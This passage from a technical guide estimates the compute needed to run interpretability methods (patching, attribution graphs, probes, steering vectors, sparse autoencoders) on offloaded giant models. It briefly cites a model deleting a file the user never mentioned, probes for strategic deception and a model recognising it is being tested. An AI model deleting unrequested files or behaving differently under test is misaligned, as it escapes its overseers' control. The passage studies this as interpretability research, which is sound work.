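Patching finer components exactly also takes a lot of computation. Llama 405B has 128 attention heads in each layer, so patching each head at each of 20 positions takes over 320,000 runs and about 14 hours of arithmetic. Its feed-forward layers have 6.7 million neurons in total, and patching each neuron at the same positions would take most of a year.

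Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement value − original value)

For a component with many numbers, such as an attention head, the program adds up these products. According to Lasy and colleagues, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of thousands of forward passes. With offloading, both prompts can share one forward pass, so the program reads the weights twice, once in each direction. Reading Llama 405B's weights twice from CPU memory takes about 65 seconds.

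The estimate treats the rest of the model as a straight line, which it isn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Earlier corrections looked at the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the layers after it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and corrections based on the local value gave errors above 750%.

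They propose a reliability score, the size of ½ δᵀHδ divided by the size of the estimated effect. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is good. If the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and can reverse the estimate's sign. Calculating the correction takes one more backward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

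Offloading makes it practical to check a gradient-based ranking of attention heads by patching some of them exactly. One 32-second pass through the weights can process 200 patched runs of a 20-token prompt. After using gradients to rank all the heads, the researcher can patch the top 150 and should use the other 50 runs for randomly chosen heads with low estimates. If some of these have large effects, the gradient ranking is missing important heads.

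In a mixture of experts, a patch can also make the router pick a different expert. This changes the output abruptly, and a gradient can't capture that change. Exact patching includes it, so it is especially worthwhile for K3 and similar models.

### Reading the weights backwards

Since Accelerate can't supply these gradients for a large model, a custom program has to load each layer a second time.

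1. Load the layers from first to last, run the prompts through each one, save the input to every layer and free the weights.
2. Calculate the logit difference and its gradient with respect to the last layer's output.
3. Load the layers from last to first. Rerun each layer on its saved input, let PyTorch differentiate that single layer, save the gradients of interest and pass the gradient of the layer's input to the layer before.

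The saved inputs for Llama 405B take about 4 MB per token across all layers, so a 1,000-token prompt needs only about 4 GB. The researcher can test the program on a small model by comparing its gradients with those from ordinary PyTorch.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that streaming in both directions works at a large scale. The system trains models on a single GPU while keeping all the weights in CPU memory. Like Doubleword's version of SGLang, it uses two GPU buffers to overlap copying with computing, and it ran 31% slower without the second buffer. On an H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of CPU memory, it trained models of up to 120 billion parameters.

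| GPU | CPU memory | Model size | Sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, 96 GB | 480 GB | 32 billion | more than 250 TFLOP/s |
| A100, 80 GB | 600 GB | 32 billion | 114 TFLOP/s |
| RTX A6000, 48 GB | 251 GB | 14 billion | 57 TFLOP/s |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 251 GB | 14 billion | 30 TFLOP/s |

MegaTrain reaches these speeds with large batches, more than 100,000 tokens at a time on the GH200. With one short prompt, the GPU would mostly wait for weights, so the transfer speed would matter more. Yuan, Sun and colleagues give a transfer speed of about 26 GB/s for a PCIe 4 slot, close to the value in the Llama example.

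A circuit study needs less memory than training because it leaves the weights unchanged. Training takes at least 12 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A circuit study requires storing only the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, so the machine with 1.5 TB could hold all of Llama 405B.

MegaTrain would need changes to differentiate a logit difference instead of a training loss, and to return gradients for activations instead of weights. It should also save the input to every layer. MegaTrain normally saves activations only every few layers, then loads each block of layers twice during the backward pass, once to recompute the missing activations and once to calculate gradients. This is sensible for huge batches, but for a single prompt it means reading the weights three times instead of twice.

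Supporting models that don't fit in CPU memory would also require adding reads from an SSD, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues leave to future work. In a mixture of experts, the program can load exactly the experts needed for the backward pass in advance, because the forward pass has already determined which ones each layer used.

### Attribution graphs

Patching measures how much a component matters but doesn't show what it does. Attribution graphs are meant to show both, by mapping how interpretable features influence one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current method at Anthropic.

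This kind of circuit study relies on transcoders, which are separate networks trained to predict the output of a model's feed-forward step from that step's input. A transcoder has many more internal units, called features, than there are numbers in each of the model's vectors. Only a few features are active on any token, and many features respond to a recognisable concept. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer's feed-forward step. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

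To build the graph, the program first runs the model on the prompt. It then freezes the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors that the model uses to normalize its vectors. With these fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

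contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

One backward pass from a target feature t gives the contribution of every earlier feature to t. Repeating this for every target feature and for the most likely output tokens completes the graph. The program then removes the weakest connections.

Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer, an open-source program for this. On the Dallas prompt, the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and strengthened features for California, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Such interventions are essential because a graph describes an approximation of the model and may miss what the model really does. The graph also can't explain why one token attended to another, because the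 method freezes the attention patterns.

circuit-tracer expects the whole model on one GPU, and Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It does use offloading, but for the transcoders. They are often much larger than the model, so the program leaves the part that turns features back into vectors, the decoders, on disk until it needs them. Its alternative backend, which supports more kinds of models, can't offload the model during attribution.

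Running the method on an offloaded giant model should still be fast. Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at the feed-forward outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization divisors. The gradient then flows only through the direct connections between layers and through the value and output weights, which are the attention weights that carry information from one token to another. The backward pass therefore doesn't need the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the model. In Llama 405B, the value and output weights are 72 GB of the 810 GB total, so transferring them through a 25 GB/s slot takes about 3 seconds.

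The settings listed on the program's later package page, *circuit-tracer*, allow up to 7,500 features per graph and process 256 of them at a time. That makes about 30 backward passes, or a minute and a half of loading, after one full forward pass of 32 seconds. (K3 would need some new theory first, since 69 of its layers keep a fixed-size state instead of an ordinary attention pattern, and someone would have to work out what to freeze.)

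The main obstacle is that nobody seems to have published transcoders for a giant model. The package page lists none for models larger than Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's collection, in which Gemma 3 27B is also the largest model. The page does list transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture of experts, so that design does not itself rule them out.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports cross-layer transcoders with 65,536 features for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. If every layer has that many features and each feature can write to all later layers, the decoders would contain about 1.7 trillion weights, 25 times as many as the model has. Training them would be a huge project, so the claim needs confirmation. Even this model is only about a sixth the size of Llama 405B.

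The company Goodfire has trained sparse autoencoders on larger models. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two that it released for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, and *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one trained on a single layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations at one place, but an attribution graph needs transcoders, which imitate the feed-forward steps, for every layer. For Llama 405B, even transcoders with only eight features for each number in the model's vectors would have 540 billion weights in total, more than the model itself, and would need training data from all 126 layers.

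### Using the model's own neurons

A researcher can avoid transcoders by building the circuit from the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this works better than expected. Most of the field had considered it hopeless for years, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

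One study examined how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. It used RelP, an attribution method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations during the backward pass but leaves the forward pass unchanged. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the older method tested.

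*ADAG* (2026) traced a neuron circuit for the Dallas question in Qwen3 32B. It found groups of neurons for capitals in general and for particular states, and the circuit was cleaner than the one in Llama 3.1 8B. This is encouraging for circuit studies of larger models, though one example is weak evidence.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain these results. In the later layers of the models studied, many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, these near-copies accounted for 83% of all feature activity in late layers. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did.

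Neurons are worse for early layers and for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature did respond to the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons succeeded in 20% of cases, perhaps because such models have so many of them. K3's experts should have about 127 million neurons in total, judging by their size.

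RelP's backward pass goes through the feed-forward layers, so it needs nearly all the weights. For Llama 405B, the forward and backward passes still take only about half a minute each. Finding out what the neurons respond to takes longer, because no published descriptions exist for these models and the researcher has to collect examples from a large body of text.

### What one prompt can establish

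For a fixed pair of prompts, a patching result has no sampling error. If replacing an activation changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, that activation affects the answer on that prompt, and rerunning the experiment will give the same result up to rounding. Researchers often want to explain a model's output on one particular prompt. For example, if K3 deletes a file that the user never mentioned, a researcher can save the text up to that decision and use patching to find which earlier passage led to the deletion.

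The effect depends on the replacement. Replacing Dallas with Oakland tests for information that distinguishes those two cities, including their states, while replacing it with Houston tests only for information that distinguishes two cities in Texas. Several alternative prompts are therefore worth using even for one original, especially as they can all share a single pass through the weights.

Patching components separately isn't enough to explain how they work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two attention heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Suppose that patching B changes the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers often assume that B would have the same effect if A were different, but patching one head at a time generally can't test this.

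Take a simple case in which each head's output is a single number, a or b, and B normally computes b = ma + c. When the researcher patches A, B recomputes, so b − ma − c stays zero. When the researcher patches only B, A keeps its original value a₀, so a − a₀ stays zero. The product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is therefore zero in every experiment that patches one head at a time. Two theories that differ by any multiple of this term make the same predictions for all those experiments, yet they disagree about what happens when both heads change.

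In real models, this kind of interaction was only partly hidden. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the interaction's measured mean square was more than ten times as large when both components were patched together.

One paper proposes a direct test with four runs, which combine the original or changed version of A with the original or replaced version of B. B's effect carries over if it is the same for both versions of A. In a well-known GPT-2 small circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence, changing the earlier head (A) altered the later head's (B's) effect by a median of only 2.6%. The result held in all eight sentence templates when the test was repeated on 24 new prompts. The paper still calls the finding exploratory, and it covers only one connection in one small model.

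With offloading, this test takes about a minute on Llama 405B for 20 components and a 20-token prompt. The components form 190 pairs, and each pair needs two runs beyond the single patches, which comes to 7,600 tokens.

### How many more prompts a general claim needs

One prompt can't show that a model generally finds capitals by first identifying the state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the exact effect of a connection between two components in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts of the same type. For gradient estimates of the effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

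The circuits also varied with the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from each set of prompts and repeated the whole search on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 across their models and tasks. Changing the search settings could alter the circuits even more. In one test on Llama 3.2 1B, two settings produced circuits with an overlap of less than 0.1.

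These results come from two small model families and three simple tasks, and mostly concern gradient-based searches. Circuits in the 1-billion-parameter Llama varied more than those in GPT-2 small, so there is no reason to expect larger models to have more stable circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

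The number of prompts needed depends on the claim. If the standard deviation of one component's effect across prompts is half its mean, 25 prompts determine the average to within about 10%. Gradient estimates need 100 prompts or more for the same precision. A claim about a complete circuit needs more, because many components have effects close to the cut-off. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. The prompts should also vary in wording, since 100 sentences from one template only support a claim about that template.

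| Claim | Reasonable evidence | Time for Llama 405B from CPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| This activation changed the answer here | One prompt, several replacements | About 30 seconds |
| This component usually matters for such questions | 25–100 new prompts in several wordings, patched exactly | Up to a minute |
| These components form the circuit for the task | About 300 pairs, a separate test set and a resampling check | About 5 minutes |

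These times assume 20-token prompts and layer-by-layer batching. If the program saves each component's score separately for every prompt, the researcher can resample from the saved scores with almost no extra weight passes.

Hanna and colleagues describe merging attribution graphs from many prompts into one account of a task as an unsolved problem, and labelling the features is still largely manual. It is more practical to use one graph to form a hypothesis and then test its main components by exact patching on new prompts.

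A researcher who has set up an offloaded model for one short prompt has little reason to test only one. Writing 100 well-matched pairs of short prompts will take much longer than running them. Long transcripts take more computing time. Testing one component on 100 pairs of 5,000 tokens each takes about three and a half hours of arithmetic on Llama 405B.

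## Collecting activations for probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also collect activations from many texts and look for patterns that hold across them. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that changes the model's behaviour when added during a run. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is honest, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many more interpretable features. Researchers can build all three from existing text, so the model doesn't have to generate any. One pass through the weights is often enough for a steering vector or a probe, but a sparse autoencoder needs so much text that the arithmetic takes weeks on one GPU.

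### The layer-by-layer algorithm

Layer-by-layer batching makes one pass serve all the texts:

1. Split every text into tokens, look up the starting vector of each token and store all the vectors in CPU memory.
2. Load one layer's weights onto the GPU.
3. Send the texts through that layer in batches that fit on the GPU, and replace each stored vector with the layer's output.
4. Save the outputs the study needs, labelled with their text and position.
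5. Free the layer's weights, load the next layer and repeat from step 3.

This works because each layer depends only on the previous layer's outputs for the same text, and all the tokens are known from the start. It can't reduce the number of passes when the model is generating text, because each new token has to go through every layer before the next one can start.

The stored vectors also have to move to the GPU and back for each layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token's vector takes up about 33 kB, so 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens need 6.6 GB. Each round trip takes about 2.6 microseconds per vector at 25 GB/s, compared with 64 microseconds for the layer's arithmetic. It is better to keep the vectors in memory than on an SSD, where they would share bandwidth with the weights. Kimi K3 needs more storage because its layers also use the outputs of earlier blocks.

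A run can stop at the last layer the study needs. If that layer is halfway through the model, stopping there halves both the weights it has to load and the arithmetic.

### How much to save

The saved activations take up

bytes = tokens × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Saving one vector per token at each layer takes 1.97 GB at two bytes per number. Saving the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps as well brings the total to 5.9 GB.

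For K3, the activations from 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each take up 2.9 GB at one layer and 267 GB at all 93. Most probes need only one vector per text, either the last token's or the average over all tokens. Pooling, which means reducing each text to one vector before saving, cuts disk use roughly a hundredfold, according to lmprobe's *HuggingFace Activation Datasets*. Saving only the activations for each prompt's last token takes 1.3 GB for all of K3's layers.

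Pooling can't be undone, so changing the method later means running the model again. With an offloaded model, saving both the last token's activations and the average over tokens is worthwhile, because writing two small files takes much less time than another pass. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends storing activations on disk for probes that use a single layer, because storage and loading time grow with the number of layers. Pooled vectors are small enough that a researcher can still save them for every layer and choose between layers afterwards.

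### Programs that do this

The Python library lmprobe has a disk-offload mode that follows the algorithm above. lmprobe's *Large Model Inference* lists 671 billion parameters as the largest size tested, with DeepSeek-V3 as the example. The library reads the published weight files one layer at a time and never holds the whole model in CPU memory. It converts DeepSeek's 8-bit weights to 16 bits while loading them. It can also save the router's scores for all the experts, so a researcher can test whether the choice of experts reveals a property that the activations don't.

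lmprobe takes about 18 seconds to load one of DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers, so loading all 61 of the model's layers should take about 18 minutes. A mixture-of-experts layer is roughly 11 GB in 8-bit form, so lmprobe loads only about 0.6 GB/s, while a fast SSD can deliver ten times as much. Either the drive was slow or converting and packing the experts took most of the time.

According to the same documentation, 20,000 prompts take roughly as long as 100. This is nearly true for short prompts. At 20 tokens each, 20,000 prompts need about 5 minutes of arithmetic at 100 TFLOP/s, since DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. At 200 tokens each, they need 49 minutes, almost three times as long as the loading.

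lmprobe's other mode for large models, "chunked", is meant for models that fit in CPU memory, but it moves the weights to the GPU again for every batch of prompts. With the default of 8 prompts per batch, transfers for 1,000 prompts on Llama 405B would take 67 minutes, compared with 32 seconds for layer-by-layer batching. The disk mode needs about 22 GB of GPU memory for one DeepSeek-V3 layer in 16-bit form and would need about 60 GB for a K3 layer, so a program for K3 on a gaming card would have to convert a few experts at a time.

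lmprobe's documentation gives no total running time for a giant model and names no study that used the disk mode on one. The ready-made activation dataset in lmprobe's *Tutorial* covers 7,600 true and false statements, but it comes from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

fpwap, a similar library, does have measured timings. They come from a desktop with an RTX 5090 (32 GB), 128 GB of CPU memory and a fast SSD. The times here are calculated from the published speeds.

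| Model | Texts of 128 tokens | Tokens per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,024 | 1,026 | 2 minutes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10,000 | 1,221 | 17 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 | 45.7 | 12 minutes |

On the 70B model, processing about ten times as many texts took eight times as long, so arithmetic was already the main limit in the smaller run. In the 405B run, the GPU was probably waiting for weights, which arrived at an average of only 1.12 GB/s. The same GPU achieved about 170 TFLOP/s on the large 70B run but only 37 on the 405B run. At 170 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic for 405B would have taken less than 3 of the 12 minutes. However, according to the documentation, all the disk reads happened during computation and added no time. If the GPU was in fact waiting for weights, four times as many texts would have taken hardly any longer.

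On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, fpwap was 7.25 times as fast as Accelerate's CPU offloading. In its developers' test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the activations at every layer matched those from an ordinary run bit for bit when the batch size was the same. fpwap can't yet resume an interrupted run, a serious drawback for jobs that last many hours.

FlexGen used this basic schedule before either library existed, and proved that it moves at most twice as much data as the best possible schedule.

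### How much text each method needs

The table compares the three methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters. It assumes the weights take up about 600 GB, the SSD reads at 7 GB/s and the GPU sustains 100 TFLOP/s.

| Method | Example | Tokens | Reading the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 150 pairs of 100-token prompts | 30,000 | 1.4 minutes | 19 seconds |
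| Probe | 2,000 prompts of 300 tokens | 600,000 | 1.4 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Goodfire's collection | 3 billion | 10 hours | 22 days |

A run on this machine is transfer-bound up to about 130,000 tokens, according to the crossover formula. The SSD therefore limits how fast we can make a steering vector, which takes fewer tokens than that, while the GPU limits training a sparse autoencoder, which takes more. Either can limit a probe, depending on the length of its prompts.

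### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The program records both prompts' activations at one layer, a⁺ and a⁻, and averages the differences over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs this average needs to become stable. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun compared vectors from small random samples with the vector from all 500 pairs. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was above 0.9 for most sets with 100 pairs, and above 0.95 with 150. These values are slightly inflated because the samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

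A small pilot can show how many pairs a new study needs. Let p be the average cosine similarity between the differences from two separate pairs. If whatever the differences don't share is random noise, the vector's similarity to the one from unlimited pairs is about

1 / √(1 + (1 − p) / (pn))

With p = 0.1, 10 pairs give a similarity of 0.73 and 50 pairs give 0.92. With p = 0.05, 50 pairs give 0.85 and 100 give 0.92. Twenty pilot pairs give 190 comparisons, which is enough to estimate p roughly.

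A high p also suggests that steering will work better. Braun found that behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions were easier to steer, and that fewer prompts for those behaviours reacted in the wrong direction. If p is close to zero, more pairs will make the vector stable but probably won't make it useful.

### Probes

Published studies have trained probes on anything from a handful of examples to several thousand. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) varied the training set from 10 to 590 conversations, written by other language models, for probes on Gemma 3 27B. It measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

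Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably at 110–170 training examples, and most probes for harmful replies did so at 110–350. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of these instruction probes by up to 0.21, compared with a few hundredths for the other two concepts.

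Checkervarty traced most of the gap to the variety of cases within a concept. For a single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples typically gave half the possible improvement, whichever concept the probe was learning. Examples of one high-stakes situation also helped the probe detect others. Unjustified refusals and embellished summaries are both failures to follow instructions, but examples of one helped much less with detecting the other. A researcher should therefore list the kinds of case a concept includes and collect some examples of each.

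Sometimes the behaviour is too rare to collect many examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained honesty probes on Llama 3.3 70B with 1 to 150 dishonest answers in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With 10 or fewer dishonest answers, adding 340 honest ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.055 compared with a balanced training set. With 50 or more, the gain was only 0.007. Honest answers are easy to find, and a few hundred extra texts take little time to process with layer-by-layer batching, so they are worth including.

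In a spam-detection test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. This is encouraging for giant models, but spam is an easy concept, and the trend had exceptions.

A probe that raises alarms needs more data to set its threshold. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would trigger the probe, which then caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the result on Llama 3.3 70B, using 1,000 ordinary answers to set the threshold. With 100 answers, a 1% threshold would depend on a single one, and even with 1,000, only 10 lie above it, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

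Probing models of this size normally takes a cluster. *vLLM-Lens*, a post about a vLLM add-on for interpretability, reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 texts in 4 minutes 26 seconds with Kimi K2.5 on four nodes of four H100 GPUs each, and in 3 minutes 22 seconds with DeepSeek V3.2. Such a job should also take only minutes on one GPU with offloaded weights, unless the texts are long, because an SSD can deliver even K3's weights in under four minutes. As a reason to probe such large models, the post cites work that found signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

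### What a small sample does to a probe

A K3 activation has 7,168 numbers. A linear probe on it can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 7,169 examples, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on 200 training prompts is no evidence that the probe has learned anything. The probe may have overfit, meaning that it picked up accidents of those prompts, and only testing it on new prompts can show whether it did.

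Penalising large weights in the probe reduces overfitting. A useful test is to shuffle the labels, train again and check that accuracy on new prompts falls to chance. This takes seconds because the activations are already on disk, so the large model doesn't have to run again. lmprobe's *Language Model Probe Library* also includes classifiers that use only the words of the text, or only its length. If one of them does as well as the probe, the activations may have added nothing.

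*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model represents the options it doesn't choose. Its main probe was right on 2% of paired test cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacks such representations, because the probe may not have been sensitive enough. A researcher with few examples should therefore also train a probe for something the model certainly represents. If that probe fails too, the sample is probably too small.

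Small samples also make the probe's direction unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a direction separating examples of a concept from N random examples falls in proportion to 1/N. In their comparison, subtracting one group's average from the other's gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing time.

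However, the proof keeps the concept examples fixed. If a direction is built from 20 lies and 100,000 honest answers, replacing the honest answers will hardly change it, but replacing the lies may change it a lot. lmprobe's bootstrap option can reveal this by retraining the probe on random resamples of the data and reporting how much the resulting probes disagree about each text.

More data can help even after a direction is stable. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), fitting a linear probe on the full training set instead of part of it raised AUROC on new questions by 0.054 for a small Llama model and 0.033 for a small Qwen model.

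A small test set gives a wide margin of error. If a probe gets 80% of 50 test prompts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. With 500 test prompts, the range narrows to 76–84%. Choosing the best layer makes a small test set even more misleading. If none of K3's 93 layers contained any information about the property, the best one could still score around 67% on 50 balanced prompts by luck, assuming the layers' errors were independent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting accuracy on another. A small test set rarely saves enough time to be worthwhile, since 500 extra prompts of 200 tokens take about three and a half minutes of arithmetic for K3.

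### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has to learn many thousands of features, some of which appear in very few texts, so it needs far more data than a probe. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough for an autoencoder on a smaller model, but one on Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. The company collected activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which took up 33 TB after compression. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in six hours.

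Goodfire kept the weights in GPU memory and used a modified version of SGLang. Most of the engineering went into moving activations off the GPUs without stalling computation, and recording which text and position each activation came from, since SGLang mixes and splits texts to keep the GPUs busy.

A single GPU at 100 TFLOP/s would need 22 days for the same arithmetic. Goodfire used 80 GPUs for six hours, or 20 GPU-days, which works out at about 112 TFLOP/s per GPU. With ideal batching, an offloaded GPU would therefore be almost as efficient as each of Goodfire's, but the work would take much longer because one GPU would be doing the work of 80.

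The program can't process all 3 billion tokens in one pass, because the vectors passed between layers would take up 43 TB. If 100 GB of CPU memory is set aside for these vectors, it can process 7 million tokens at a time and needs about 430 passes. Reading the weights 430 times takes 10 hours, which can overlap with the 22 days of arithmetic. At this scale, the running time depends on the number of tokens, and faster storage hardly reduces it.

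Without batching, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take far too long. It would take 56 years at 1.7 tokens per second, the speed a MacBook reached when generating text with Kimi K2.5, and nearly two centuries at about half a token per second, WARP's speed with K3.

Several changes would make the project smaller. Stopping at a layer halfway through the model cuts the 22 days to 11. Training the autoencoder on each batch of activations as it arrives, then deleting the batch, avoids storing 33 TB. An autoencoder trained on only one kind of text may also be enough. Goodfire, for example, trained one of its two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 on a dataset of mathematical reasoning. A single GPU could process 30 million tokens with K2 Thinking in a little over five hours, but nobody seems to have shown that so little text is enough for a model of this size, even if it is all of one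 kind.

Researchers who only want to detect one property usually don't need an autoencoder. The podcast Latent Space discusses cases, such as detecting harmful intent and personal data, where classifiers trained on raw activations did better than those trained on autoencoder features.

### Testing a steering vector

A probe can be tested on stored activations, but testing a steering vector requires running the model, because the vector is meant to change what the model writes. Comparing vectors with each other doesn't show whether they work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors for Qwen 3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 across different kinds of hints in the prompt, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour. In another case, a vector from one set of questions pointed in a different direction from the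 others but still worked on a new set.

Multiple-choice questions allow a quick first test, because the answer is a single token. Desai and colleagues used questions that end in A or B, and found that the outputs of models up to Llama 3.1 70B shifted steadily as they increased the vector's strength. With offloading, all the layers and strengths can share one pass. Trying 10 layers and 4 strengths on 50 questions of 60 tokens takes 120,000 tokens, or 16 minutes of arithmetic on Llama 405B.

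A steering vector that changes multiple-choice answers may still fail in ordinary text, and Braun notes that strong steering can make the text worse. To check for both problems, a researcher has to generate text. Suppose the researcher wants 200-token answers to 50 prompts, once without steering and once at each of two steering strengths. With Llama 405B in CPU memory, 50 answers can share each pass, and the three sets take about five and a half hours. With K3 on a laptop at half a token per second, the same 150 answers take 17 hours, or a week if each includes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Making the vector takes a few minutes on a machine with a fast GPU.

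## Evaluations that generate text, and how many samples they need

Probes and circuit studies mostly use existing text, but an evaluation often needs the model to generate text, for example to measure how often it solves a problem or lies to a user. Each token it generates requires another pass through the weights, so offloading reduces the number of answers a researcher can collect, which limits what the evaluation can show.

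### From seconds per pass to answers per week

With its weights in CPU memory, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 32 seconds per pass. Each token needs one pass, so a 1,000-token answer takes nine hours. The GPU can generate several answers at once in that time if it has room for their KV caches. The cache takes about 0.52 MB per token, so a 1,000-token answer to a 200-token prompt needs 0.62 GB, and 24 such answers need 15 GB. That fits on a 32 GB card alongside the 13 GB of buffers for two layers' weights. At 24 answers every nine hours, the GPU can generate about 450 answers in a week.

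For other lengths and machines, the calculation is

answers per week = 604,800 / (T × t) × M / (c × (S + T))

where 604,800 is the number of seconds in a week, T is the length of the answer in tokens, S is the length of the prompt, t is the time of one pass, M is the memory for the cache and c is the cache per token. T appears twice because a longer answer takes more passes and also leaves room for fewer answers at once. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, only two or three answers fit in the 15 GB and each takes 90 hours, so the weekly total falls to about 5. Answers ten times as long have cut the sample by a factor of about 85.

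In a mixture-of-experts model, how long a pass takes also depends on how many answers share it. The next table is for Kimi K3 with its experts on a 7 GB/s SSD. It assumes uniform routing and enough memory for all the caches, and it counts only the time spent reading experts.

| Answers written together | Time per pass | 1,000-token answers per week | 10,000-token answers per week |
|---|---|---|---|
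| 1 | 3.7 seconds | 160 | 16 |
| 16 | 52 seconds | 190 | 19 |
| 64 | 142 seconds | 270 | 27 |
| 256 | 205 seconds | 760 | 76 |

Writing 16 answers together is hardly faster than writing them one at a time, because each text needs mostly different experts. Batching helps only when the texts already use nearly all the experts, so that another text adds almost no weights to read. K3 always reasons before it replies, so the last column is the realistic one, though judging by measured speeds, the true figures are probably about half those shown.

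A mixture-of-experts model that fits in CPU memory is much faster. KTransformers generated 10.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 on a server with two 80 GB GPUs. At that speed, it could generate about 6,300 answers of 1,000 tokens in a week, or 630 of 10,000 tokens. For evaluations with long answers, buying enough CPU memory to avoid reading weights from the SSD matters more than almost any choice of software.

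### FlexGen and its successors

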